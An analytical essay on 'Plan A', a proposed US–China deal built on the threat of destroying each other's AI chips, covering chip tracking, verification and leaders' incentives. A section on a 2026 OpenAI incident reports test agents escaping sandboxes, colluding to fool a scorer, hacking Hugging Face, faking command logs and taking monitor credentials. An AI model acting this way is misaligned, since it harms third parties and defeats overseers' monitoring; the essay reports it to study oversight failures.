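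Kokotajlo also suspects that changing an AI's design is more dangerous than building a bigger version of a familiar one. A new design might break the techniques that kept the old one under control. He would therefore rather get more capable AI from more chips than from new methods. He doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, plausibly could in a few years. Running that many would take an enormous amount of hardware.

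Hardware is also harder to steal than ideas. In a reply under Larsen's post, someone on the plan's side said that new algorithms would spread to covert projects but new chips would not, and that this was one reason to let compute grow and restrain algorithms.

Davidson agrees that increasing capabilities through hardware is probably safer in itself, but points out that somebody will eventually have to learn to align neuralese. He leans towards holding hardware back first, which is one of the alternatives to Plan A. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement went further, arguing that worthwhile safety research needs almost no computing and will not need much for decades. On that view, the extra chips add danger and very little safety.

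Even if the optimists are right about safety research, the benefit would come from the extra chips. The commitment would only make having those chips less dangerous, so its value here depends on how badly researchers need them.

### A deal that rivals could accept

Kokotajlo assumes that the United States and China do not trust each other at all. A promise to stop AI research at a certain level would therefore do little to reassure either, however sincere it was. The power to destroy the other side's chips would reassure them more, because a government keeps that power even if the other breaks its promise. Kokotajlo wants no country to be able to do something that convinces a major power it is about to lose everything. He expects the threat to work mostly without being carried out, by discouraging the kinds of research that would frighten a rival most.

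Under the terms, China would receive a much larger share of the world's compute and the ability to destroy American chips. The United States would give up much of its lead but could expect to recover it if the deal failed. Davidson worries that Plan A would otherwise leave China much better placed to win a race. Destroying both sides' chips would cancel China's gains in hardware.

But the clause that reassures Washington gives Beijing a reason to refuse. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports that two commentators, Yishan and Prakash, doubt that China would accept a deal that kept it permanently behind. China would be much closer to equality while Plan A lasted, but would return to a tenth of America's hardware if the plan ended. Beijing might well demand a larger reserve, which would mean more chips that nobody could destroy.

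Friedman objects more generally that making infrastructure vulnerable does not necessarily produce stability. During a crisis, a government that expects to lose its chips within days may use them at once. The commitment would calm the two countries only if each believed the other could stop it before it gained anything from using its chips.

### A lever that stops everyone

Proposals to control chips also raise the fear that whoever can shut the chips down will use that power against people they dislike. Ramez Naam, a writer and technologist quoted by thezvi, accepts that Plan A's aims are anti-authoritarian but calls its proposals profoundly authoritarian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies by setting out the rules. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, owners would need permission to resell chips, and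 eventually either the United States or China could halt the chips at any time.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the kind of switch matters as much as having one. In a comment that thezvi also quotes, he compares a switch that lets a few powerful actors cut off chosen opponents and exempt themselves with one that lets any of two to five actors bring on a "global compute winter" that affects everyone, including themselves. He considers the second a big improvement because it concentrates less power. A government that must give up its own AI to stop a rival's has little use for the switch as a way to dominate others.

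Windows Central reported his earlier, related proposal for a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. Under the fivefold estimate, a 99% cut would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of 25, exactly enough to cancel the overhang of 2033. By 2040, cancelling the overhang would require a cut of 99.99%.

Plan A would be less symmetrical than Buterin's description implies. The United States would stop China's chips, and American chips would stop only because China retaliated. If the United States had secretly found a way to keep its own chips running, it would have the selective weapon Buterin fears. Petrie's security blocks make selection technically easy, since a government could sign licences for some chips and not others.

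One remedy would be a single authorisation that either keeps every chip in the world running or stops them all. The more equally a shutdown affects everyone, the harder it is to abuse, and in this case nobody could exempt itself without defeating the chips' own security. But the shutdown also becomes harder to use in an emergency, because a government dealing with one reckless company would have to switch off everyone's hardware and would hesitate much longer before acting.

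### When the build-up is worth the risk

A simple invented calculation illustrates how effective the commitment would have to be. It is not a forecast, and neither Davidson nor the AI Futures Project uses it. It compares a deal that lets compute grow with a similar deal that does not. Gains and losses are measured in points, where one point is equivalent in value to a one-percentage-point change in the chance of catastrophe.

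- G is the gain from the extra compute, including safer AI and greater wealth.
- d is the chance that the deal breaks down.
- L is the added loss if a race then starts with the overhang still in place.
- s is the chance that destruction works in time.
- C is the cost of destroying the chips.

If the deal breaks down, the parties lose L when destruction fails and C when it succeeds. The build-up is worthwhile only if:

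G > d[(1 − s)L + sC]

Suppose G is 5, d is 0.4, L is 25 and C is 5. With no means of destruction, s is zero and the expected loss is 0.4 × 25 = 10, twice the gain. With perfect destruction, the expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the build-up is clearly worthwhile. The expected loss equals the gain when s is 0.625, so the build-up is worthwhile only if destruction works in time in more than five out of eight breakdowns.

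| Change to the example | Value that s must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| Chance of breakdown falls to 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of breakdown rises to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Cost of destruction rises to 10 | 0.83 |
| Gain from compute falls to 3 | 0.875 |
| Loss from a race with the overhang rises to 100 | 0.92 |
| Gain from compute falls to 1 | No value is high enough |

The right value of L depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson observes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could not be much worse. L could then be at most about one point. If there would have been no explosion without the deal and the risk was only 10%, L could be very large.

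L would also tend to rise through the 2030s as chips accumulated, while s fell because governments had less time to act. A build-up that made sense in 2031 might no longer make sense in 2036, unless the extra chips had become much more useful. Stopping construction then would not restore the original position, because the overhang would already exist.

The chance of success, s, is the product of three probabilities. Somebody must notice the danger in time, a government that has noticed must decide to act, and the destruction must then work. If each step has an 80% chance, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, which is below the 62.5% that the build-up in the example needs to pass the test. To reach 62.5%, each step would need about an 85.5% chance.

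Better hardware can improve only the last step. If governments that noticed the danger would act half the time, s could not rise above 0.5, even with perfect detection and off-switches that never failed. Kokotajlo concedes that the ability to destroy chips "doesn't help so much" if regulators misjudge the danger and allow the research to continue. All three steps must also fit within the same few days, so a government that spends most of them deciding leaves its soldiers very little time to reach a data centre.

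A weak means of destroying chips can leave the world worse off than having none, because it may persuade governments to build chips they would otherwise have refused to allow. In the example, suppose governments believe that s is 0.8. They expect a net gain of 1.4 points from the build-up, so they go ahead. If s is really 0.3, they have made the world 2.6 points worse off. If they had known they had no way to destroy the chips, they would not have built them.

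Misplaced trust in the lever could still help by deterring cheating. If everyone's belief in it cut the chance of a breakdown from 0.4 to 0.2, the build-up would be worth 1.2 points even with s at 0.3. But the deterrence would last only while potential cheats believed the lever worked. A government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the switches and exposed sites, and might learn how unreliable they were long before its rival did.

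## Would regulators notice dangerous progress in time?

Regulators would have to watch for hidden chips, for forbidden work on declared chips, and for permitted work that has become dangerous. They could probably find most chips from company records if governments cooperated. To check the work on declared chips, they would need equipment that engineers have designed but not yet built on a large scale. Nobody has a dependable way to tell when permitted work has become dangerous. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 also showed that people can see a warning, understand much of it, and still let the work go on.

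### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors would start at the fabs. If they know how many AI chips each fab has made, they can subtract the chips they count at every declared data centre to work out how many are missing. They can use sales records to decide where to look for the rest, and the biggest sites are hard to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because nobody can develop frontier AI without it.

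Five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, also hold over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The US government could account for most of the world's AI chips by auditing those companies. It would have much more trouble in China, because it would need production records from Huawei and SMIC and has no power to demand them.

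The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips with these methods, Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten. This depends on both governments giving access to their companies' records. Researchers without that access find a much smaller share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 machines found through public data, which its researchers think are only 10–20% of the total.

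The 98.5% figure is also ambiguous, because Alexander applies it both to existing chips in general and to China's chips. By Davidson's figures, China would have about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so if it hid 1.5% of its own chips, it would have hidden 0.12% of the world's. If the missing chips were 1.5% of the world's stock and all of them were in China, it would have hidden nearly a fifth of its chips. The group's estimate for a competent Chinese covert project, 0.1–1.4% of the world's compute, covers almost the whole range from 0.12% to 1.5%.

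Smuggling can make sales records misleading. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also estimates that Google's chips are equivalent to about five million H100s and make up roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total of about 20 million. If the two estimates refer to about the same time, smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A expects governments to miss.

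That does not refute the 98.5% figure. If China wanted the deal, it could declare its smuggled chips, and by 2029 they would be old and a much smaller share of a larger stock. But a government planning a covert project would already have a supply of chips with false paperwork, and its rival would know only roughly how many.

Designers could make new chips easier to track. A server would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign it with a private key and send it back. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places could narrow down the location without anyone visiting the building. The weak point is the private key, because someone who extracted it could install it in another computer in an approved city. That computer would answer the servers while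 the real chip worked somewhere else.

Inspectors would have months to look for a missing shipment, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a small hidden stock of chips would take years to produce anything like superintelligence. They would have far less time if someone cheated in a declared data centre with millions of chips.

### Checking the work on declared chips

The simplest rules would limit totals, such as the amount of computing that goes into training one model, or the share of a data centre's capacity that goes into training instead of running finished models. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working paper, expects checks on such totals to be inadequate. In an intelligence explosion, much of the computing would go into running AI researchers that write code and plan experiments. In the totals, this computing would look much like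 that used by models answering customers' questions.

Inspectors would therefore have to check individual pieces of work. The method in the working paper is roughly as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between machines. On an optical cable, a tap can be a splitter that diverts some of the light to a recorder.
2. The operator keeps a record of the code, model and inputs used in each piece of work, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If the operator later alters the record, it will no longer match the fingerprint.
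3. The inspectors then choose pieces of work at random.
4. They repeat each chosen piece on an isolated machine and compare the result with what the tap recorded.

The isolation is meant to protect secrets. Ideally, the inspectors would learn whether the results matched but nothing about the customer's question or the model's weights.

Random checks can work well even if inspectors repeat only a tiny part of the work. If a fraction p of the pieces is forbidden and inspectors check n of them, the chance that they miss every forbidden piece is:

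(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the work is forbidden, inspectors who make 300 checks have a 5% chance of missing all of it. If 0.1% is forbidden, they need about 3,000 checks to get the same odds. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference to these numbers. But this calculation assumes that the operator has recorded all its work, and that inspectors always recognise a forbidden piece when they check it. The taps help check the first assumption, because they can reveal traffic that no record explains.

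One practical difficulty is that the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, because chips round numbers and may add them in different orders. Inspectors would have to tolerate these differences without letting a cheat hide something in them.

The taps also need more development. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether enough light would remain after the split or operators would have to amplify it. Data centres also spread a single stream of data over several fibres, which makes it harder to copy. It is unclear whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps for this much traffic on a realistic timetable. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration on existing equipment that only runs finished models.

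Most specialists think these problems are solvable. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sets out workable ways to verify international AI agreements, and expects research done now to make them cheaper and less of a security risk. Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring equipment, estimates that it will take one to two years. That may be right for a first working system, but installing it in every large data centre in two rival countries, and persuading each country that the other has not tampered with it, would probably take longer.

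Armed forces would be a particular problem. Harack expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. An intelligence explosion is unlikely to start in such a device, but the same resistance could lead governments to exempt military data centres, where they could then carry out forbidden research.

Verification also has to work against an opponent that is trying to defeat it. Davidson, in his article for Forethought, doubts that anyone could make it both fast and highly reliable in those conditions. A defector might compromise the monitoring equipment or find a channel it does not cover. It could also set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should have safeguards that stop them from doing this, but admits this would be tricky because the people strengthening the equipment need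 to look for the same weaknesses.

Even perfect monitoring equipment would only confirm that an operator had done the work it declared. Someone would still have to decide whether that work was safe.

### When permitted work becomes dangerous

Nuclear deterrence relies on a clearer signal than regulators of AI would have. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to the radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada that can detect approaching missiles and bombers. The United States and Russia each know that they would see a launch by the other, and each knows that the other knows this. The paper then considers a case in which the only sign of a launch is a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who conclude that missiles have been launched or might have been. Deterrence would be much weaker, because a government tempted to attack could hope that the panel would still be arguing when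 the missiles landed.

Regulators may notice a new AI development quickly but disagree about whether it is dangerous. In an example that the AI Futures Project sets in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would allow a model to keep learning on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Under the deal, all such research is public, so companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice. The technique would be worth a lot of money. But regulators decide whether a model is safe by studying it before release, and a model that keeps learning could later gain abilities they didn't assess. The technique could also greatly help any covert project. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban.

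Everyone in the example has the same facts. They disagree about what a system that nobody has built yet would do, so more inspectors or better taps would not settle the dispute. National interests make it worse, because Chinese regulators have a reason to protect a successful company and American regulators have a reason to hold back a competitor. Each side therefore has grounds to suspect that the other's experts are not being honest.

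In the scenario, the two presidents eventually agree to ban the technique in both countries. That is a success for openness, the plan's main way of spotting danger. According to 80,000 Hours, publishing what happens in frontier training data centres should expose dangerous practices and make agreements easier to enforce. Publication would probably help, because thousands of outside researchers would catch things that a small government office would miss, and they would have no product to defend. But the example is an easy case, because the alarming result arrives early and in public, and experts immediately recognise its importance.

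A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, imagined a harder case. An Indian company publishes a paper about training data that makes its model more pleasant to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Some academics feel that the model has also become cleverer, although the standard tests do not show it. They complain to the American AI safety agency that the paper is too vague to show exactly what the company did. The agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were worried about an ocean data centre's effect on fish, and it is also dealing with complaints about a biased European model and an overly persuasive Brazilian one. By the time its talks with India make progress, European companies and two American ones have probably copied the technique. Because no catastrophe has followed, nobody makes a fuss about the missing details.

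A month later, researchers who study the inner workings of models report that a measure of scheming, meaning the tendency to deceive people in pursuit of hidden aims, may be rising, possibly because of the new technique. The agency takes another month to call the President, who is busy with a war in the Middle East. All this time, the companies have been training larger models with the technique.

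The story is satire, but its delays are ordinary. The company's paper is vague, the academics have only an impression, the measurement has two "maybes" attached to it, and each official has more urgent things to do. The commenter accepts that AI assistants would help the agency cope, but doubts that they would fix its dysfunction. Plan A lists related failures among the ways the deal could go wrong, including regulators who defer too much to companies and officials who underestimate the risks of work they approve.

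Regulators could try to rely on measurements instead of judgement, such as how much research AI systems complete without human help. This would give them an earlier and less subjective warning. But the scheming score in the story is also a measurement, and people still argue about whether the rise is real, what caused it and how high is too high.

One possible advantage of an unclear line is that cautious companies may stay well away from anything that could alarm the rival government, because they cannot tell exactly what would. But if several alarms pass without consequences, less cautious companies will take the next one less seriously.

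### What OpenAI missed in the summer of 2026

Some of the best evidence about how quickly people notice dangerous behaviour comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. In July 2026 the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers not meant to reach the internet. Some agents got out through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

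*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had been communicating through an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

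The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to agents in the test and decide not to stop them |
| 5 July | After Artifactory crashes, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it |
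| 7 July | The tests resume on a repaired system |
| 11 July | Agents first obtain secret data from Hugging Face's systems, then run their own commands there |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
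| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

Eight days passed between the first breach and the alert that led to OpenAI's discovery. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI had contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

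The eight days understate the problem, because the first warnings had come almost eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an earlier alert, on 27 June. The monitoring tool worked that day, and staff correctly established that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, but they decided that the test could continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communications.

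Barry (2026) writes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that Epoch AI had already expected frontier models to be capable of such an attack, based on expert assessments and cybersecurity tests. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Working out what had happened also took a long time. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, spread over almost three weeks. They had extremely long records from about 1,300 agents to read. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI cooperated throughout. The work would probably take longer for an inspector who had to establish the facts before a rival government would admit to anything.

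In about 7% of the records that the investigators examined, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), all the examples were tests that were easy to notice, and the investigators did not see agents alter the original source of the records. But other agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. Regulators who depend on logs and sensors would have to assume that the systems they are watching may interfere with both.

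OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of its models' written chains of thought. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

If the claim is right, the new monitoring would have given a warning at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at catching these kinds of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar ones. METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The method would also stop working if companies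 changed to models whose reasoning people can't read. And an earlier alert helps only if staff respond differently than they did on 27 June, which is presumably why the rule about pausing matters more than faster notification.

A regulator under Plan A would have some advantages over OpenAI in July. Auditors from two governments, along with outside researchers, would be looking specifically for signs of an intelligence explosion. But OpenAI owned the computers, had access to all the records and had no reason to deceive itself. A government breaking the deal would be working hard to hide it from its rival.

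### How much time governments would have

Whether eight days is too long depends on how fast the danger develops. The commitment can work only if:

detection + deliberation + execution < time to the point of no return

Response time runs from when the dangerous work starts, not from when someone raises the alarm. Suppose inspectors take five days to detect a breach, the rival government takes two days to decide what to do, and its forces or engineers take one day to disable the chips. The whole response takes eight days.

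If Davidson's 25-fold speed-up is right, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about 15 days in 2033. The response would succeed with a week to spare, when the defector had done just over half of the work. Finishing it on 2030 hardware would take the defector more than five months. In 2040, with a 625-fold speed-up, the same explosion would take about 14 hours. The response would take nearly 14 times as long as the explosion, which would be over long before the inspectors noticed anything.

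The same figures give a rough estimate of when a response of a given length would become too slow. The dates below use Davidson's assumptions, starting from the compute of early 2030.

| Total response time | Speed-up that makes it too slow | When Plan A would reach that point |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | Early 2032 |
| 8 days | 46 | Mid-2033 |
| 2 days | 183 | Early 2036 |
| 1 day | 365 | 2038 |
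| 14 hours | 625 | 2040 |

On these assumptions, governments that needed eight days would lose their protection only about four years after signing the deal in 2029. They would have to keep getting faster throughout the 2030s to stay as safe as they were at the start. These dates are only as reliable as the estimates behind them. If unavoidable waiting made up a tenth of the research, for example, eight days would still be fast enough in 2040.

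The point of no return could also come well before the explosion ends. Davidson warns that a defector might copy its new weights and methods to another site just before it lost its data centres, which would give it a decisive lead in the race to rebuild. If that became possible halfway through the explosion, governments in 2033 would have about a week to act, and a response that took eight days would be too late. People might also lose control of the AI systems earlier, and there may be no clear sign that they had.

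Automated monitoring could greatly shorten the time it takes to detect the kinds of cheating it can recognise. It would help much less in a dispute like the one over continual learning, where the experts know about the work from the beginning and the delay comes from their disagreement.

Shutdowns would also have to be faster. If each "continue" message kept chips running for three days, a defector would have up to five times as long as the whole explosion would take in 2040. The messages would have to expire within a few hours, even though this would make accidental shutdowns more likely. Even if monitors raised the alarm within an hour and the chips stopped three hours after the last message, the government would have only about ten hours to decide whether to believe the alarm.

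## Would a government that noticed go through with it?

A leader convinced that an intelligence explosion would end in disaster would probably destroy the rival's chips, even if that meant losing their own country's, but a leader who put the risk at one in ten probably would not. In his article for Forethought, Davidson worries more about this decision than about detecting a breach or reaching the data centres in time. No government has faced it, so the nearest evidence comes from 2026, when companies and officials had to respond to warnings about much smaller dangers.

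### The choice after one side cheats

Suppose China discovers that the United States has secretly started an intelligence explosion. China can destroy the American data centres, knowing that the United States will then destroy China's, or it can join the race instead.

| China's choice | New data centres | American lead in compute, on Plan A's figures for 2040 | Speed of the race that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
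| Destroy | Both countries lose them | 10 to 1 | About the same as before the deal |
| Race | Both countries keep them | 1.75 to 1 | Far faster than before the deal |

Destruction would immediately hurt Chinese citizens and companies, to prevent a disaster that might never have happened. It would also leave China further behind. If ten times more compute makes research five times faster, a Chinese project would fall from about two-thirds of an American project's speed to a fifth. The Americans might also have copied their new weights and methods to a safe place by then. A Chinese government that cared only about winning would therefore leave the American data centres alone.

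But racing is a poor option too if the cheat has a long head start. Suppose this happens in 2033, the American explosion takes 15 days, and China discovers it after five. With the same ratio of hardware, China would need about 22 days to finish its own, while the Americans would need only ten more. Destroying the chips would stretch the remaining American work to about eight months, giving China time to negotiate or find allies. This case, which Davidson does not discuss, is the best reason to think that a government might act even if it had little fear of AI itself.

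A government would have to fear its rival to go through with destroying the chips. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects the arguments for and against the idea that China would sabotage an American project, begins with the premise that China expects superintelligence in American hands to leave it almost powerless. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn is not sure China would see it that way. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not believe that a lead of a few months in AI would outweigh all that. In that case China would have much less reason to want the deal, as someone on Plan A's side conceded, and much less reason to enforce it.

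### How the threat differs from nuclear deterrence

The United States does not fire nuclear missiles at Russia because Russia would fire back, and neither side has to act to keep the peace. Davidson points out that the same logic gives the wrong result for data centres. The United States would not destroy China's data centres because China would then destroy America's, and a government that cheats is counting on that restraint. Plan A needs one government to strike even though it knows the other will strike back.

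Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness, which strategists have argued about since the 1950s. Once the enemy's missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody, so an attacker might hope that the victim would not retaliate. But by then the victim has little left to lose. A government that has just caught its rival cheating still has its data centres, factories and a working economy, and it loses them only if it acts.

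The threat does not have to be certain to deter a cheat. Let W be what success would be worth to the cheat, and C what it would lose along with its new data centres. Cheating does not pay if the chance that the rival carries out the threat is greater than:

W / (W + C)

If success is worth as much as the data centres, a 50% chance that the threat will be carried out is enough to deter a government. If success is worth nine times as much, the chance has to be above 90%. People who expect superintelligence to let one country dominate the rest must think that W, the value of success, is enormous, so for them the threat would have to be almost certain to be carried out. A government that feared losing control of its AI would put W much lower, so the threat would work best on governments that were already cautious.

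### What a leader would have to believe

The basic condition for acting is:

fall in the chance of disaster × loss from disaster > certain cost of destruction

The fall in the chance of disaster depends on three separate judgements, so the condition can also take this form:

q × b × e × D > C

- q is the chance that the alarm is genuine.
- b is the chance that a real intelligence explosion would end in disaster if nobody stopped it.
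- e is the fraction of that danger that destruction would remove.
- D is the loss from a disaster.
- C is the cost of destruction, including the rival's retaliation.

In an invented example, a disaster does 100 points of harm, losing the new chips does 10, and destroying them halves the danger. A leader who is sure of the evidence should destroy the chips if b is above 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 20%.

| Situation | Value b must exceed if the alarm is certainly genuine | Value b must exceed if the alarm is as likely to be false |
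|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 40% |
| Fabs and robots go too, so the cost rises to 30 | 60% | No value is high enough |
| The cheat has copied its weights, so destruction removes only a fifth of the danger | 50% | No value is high enough |
| A temporary cut-off that costs 2 | 4% | 8% |

Kokotajlo, who considers loss of control more likely than not, told the legal-affairs site Lawfare in August 2026 that other people put the chance at only 10%, and that even 10% is pretty scary. In the example, a leader who shared his view would destroy the chips even if the alarm had a 50% chance of being false, while a leader who believed the 10% figure would only cut the chips off for a while. The second leader might also find the situation frightening, but would not carry out the threat that Plan A relies on.

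A commenter on Davidson's article at Forethought thought that good enough verification would solve most of the problems the article raises. It would help, because going from even odds to certainty halves the belief a leader needs to go through with destruction. But the leader would still not know how dangerous an intelligence explosion is, and verification would not reduce the losses from destroying the chips.

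### The pressure to leave the chips alone

The two countries would probably lose much more from destruction in the late 2030s than in the early years of the deal, because by then it would include the fabs and robots that a cheat could use to rebuild. Plan A would keep these in special zones that the rival could easily destroy. If the economy doubled every year, destroying everything the two countries had built in the previous five years would cut their output by about 97%, to its level five years earlier.

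In Plan A's scenario, a president who caused the destruction of American compute would be cutting off most voters' incomes. Only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37, and the rest depend on a payment that the government funds from the AI economy. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that this payment would be pegged to compute and would rise from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

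Companies would lobby hard against it. Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against American export controls on its chips, and expects the pressure against destroying most of the physical economy to be orders of magnitude greater. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the industry's long-running argument that restrictions would make America fall behind China. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to the US Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition. American companies would be wrong to argue this under Plan A, since mutual destruction would increase America's lead, but Chinese companies could truthfully say that China would fall further behind.

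The leader who has to act may not be the one who signed the deal. An American president who took office in January 2029 would have to leave by January 2037, so a different president would be in charge for the last three years before 2040, when the overhang would be largest and the time to respond shortest. That president might have campaigned against the deal. Friedman notes that Plan A's own analysis gives a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Alexander also cites arms-control agreements that lapsed.

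American institutions would slow things down further. Friedman points out that private companies own the data centres, that courts rule on property and constitutional claims, and that Congress controls spending. Owners who expected to lose their data centres to Chinese retaliation could ask a judge to stop the president from acting. China's leaders would face fewer such obstacles. IAPS considers it somewhat accurate to treat China as a single decision-maker, but less accurate to treat the United States as one, since private companies there make many of the important decisions about AI. If that is right, China would be more likely to act against American cheats than the United States would be to act against Chinese ones.

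Experts would probably raise many doubts about the evidence, and all these groups would also exploit those. They would only have to persuade the president that it was worth waiting another day or two for better information, not that the alarm was false, and even that short a delay could give a cheat enough time.

### Destruction for other reasons

A government might also destroy its rival's chips even if nobody had started an intelligence explosion. 1a3orn imagines China deciding that it would gain from crippling everyone's compute because its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Suppose each economy produces 100 units, and the chips account for 40 of them in the United States and 20 in China. If both countries lost their chips, the United States would produce 60 units and China 80. China would be poorer than before, but its economy would be a third larger than America's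 instead of the same size.

The United States would have a different temptation. It could expect to lose more output, but it would recover its ten-to-one lead in compute, which might appeal to a president who thought China was catching up too fast. The reserves in cold storage therefore make cheating less dangerous for the United States in one respect, since it would be well placed for the race that followed.

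A leader might also destroy the chips rashly. In 1a3orn's other example, China refuses the deal because it worries that a senile or unstable American president might trigger their destruction, which would be quick and bloodless. Avoiding bloodshed is supposed to be one of the plan's advantages, since Kokotajlo told Lawfare that frightened governments might otherwise fire missiles at each other's data centres if the deal broke down. A bloodless method would be much better for two governments already on the brink of war, but it also removes one of the strongest reasons for an impulsive leader to hesitate, the prospect of killing people.

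Kokotajlo expects mutual destruction of chips to crash the whole economy, and relies on that cost to prevent misuse. But a high cost discourages proper use as well as misuse. If C is raised to stop a president from destroying chips over Taiwan, the same president would also need a stronger belief in AI risk before destroying them to stop an intelligence explosion. Cost alone cannot deter misuse while still allowing proper use, unless leaders fear AI much more than anything else they might quarrel about.

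A false alarm could lead to the same result even if no one had bad intentions. Friedman contrasts exposed data centres with nuclear forces built to survive a first strike. A country with missiles on submarines can wait to find out whether an attack is real, but a country with exposed data centres could lose them while it waits.

### Nothing between a complaint and destruction

Governments would be less likely to reach that point if they had an agreed way to settle disputes. 1a3orn's main criticism of Plan A is that it lacks one. In the plan, AI practices become illegal everywhere when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe. 1a3orn objects that countries sign agreements precisely to limit this kind of bargaining by force, and asks whether the plan, without such limits, is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". 1a3orn's example of an agreement that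 sets limits is the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is supposed to produce different results from a contest of power.

1a3orn does not think the gap is an oversight. Any procedure that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. If each country had one vote, they would often deadlock. If other nations voted too, neither country would want to give them the deciding vote.

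Someone from the AI Futures Project replied that they would adopt a better structure if critics could propose one that worked, but that transparency plus the threat of destruction would still improve on the status quo. This is plausible if the alternative is an unregulated race. But 1a3orn was asking whether the two governments would accept the deal. The danger from AI would seem diffuse and uncertain to them, while the risk of a rival wrecking their economy would be concrete and begin the day they signed.

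Friedman would start with narrower obligations, concessions that either side could reverse, third parties to settle disputes and a notice period before anyone could leave. Chip switches could add some intermediate penalties. A government that suspected a particular data centre could demand an explanation within hours, then withhold permission from that site alone, and only later threaten the rest. Each step would do much less damage than destroying the chips, so a leader would need less conviction to take it. But a cheat could keep working through every stage, and by 2040 even a one-day procedure would take longer than the explosion.

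### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments could save some of that time by deciding beforehand what would count as grounds for action. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Vitalik Buterin suggests that people who expect AI progress to cause serious trouble and people who do not could agree on a list of warning signs, such as a super-pandemic, unemployment above 25% or killings by autonomous drones. If enough of these happened within a certain period, both groups would become much more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they do not expect it to happen, and worriers because they do. Whichever group turned out to be wrong would find it harder to object.

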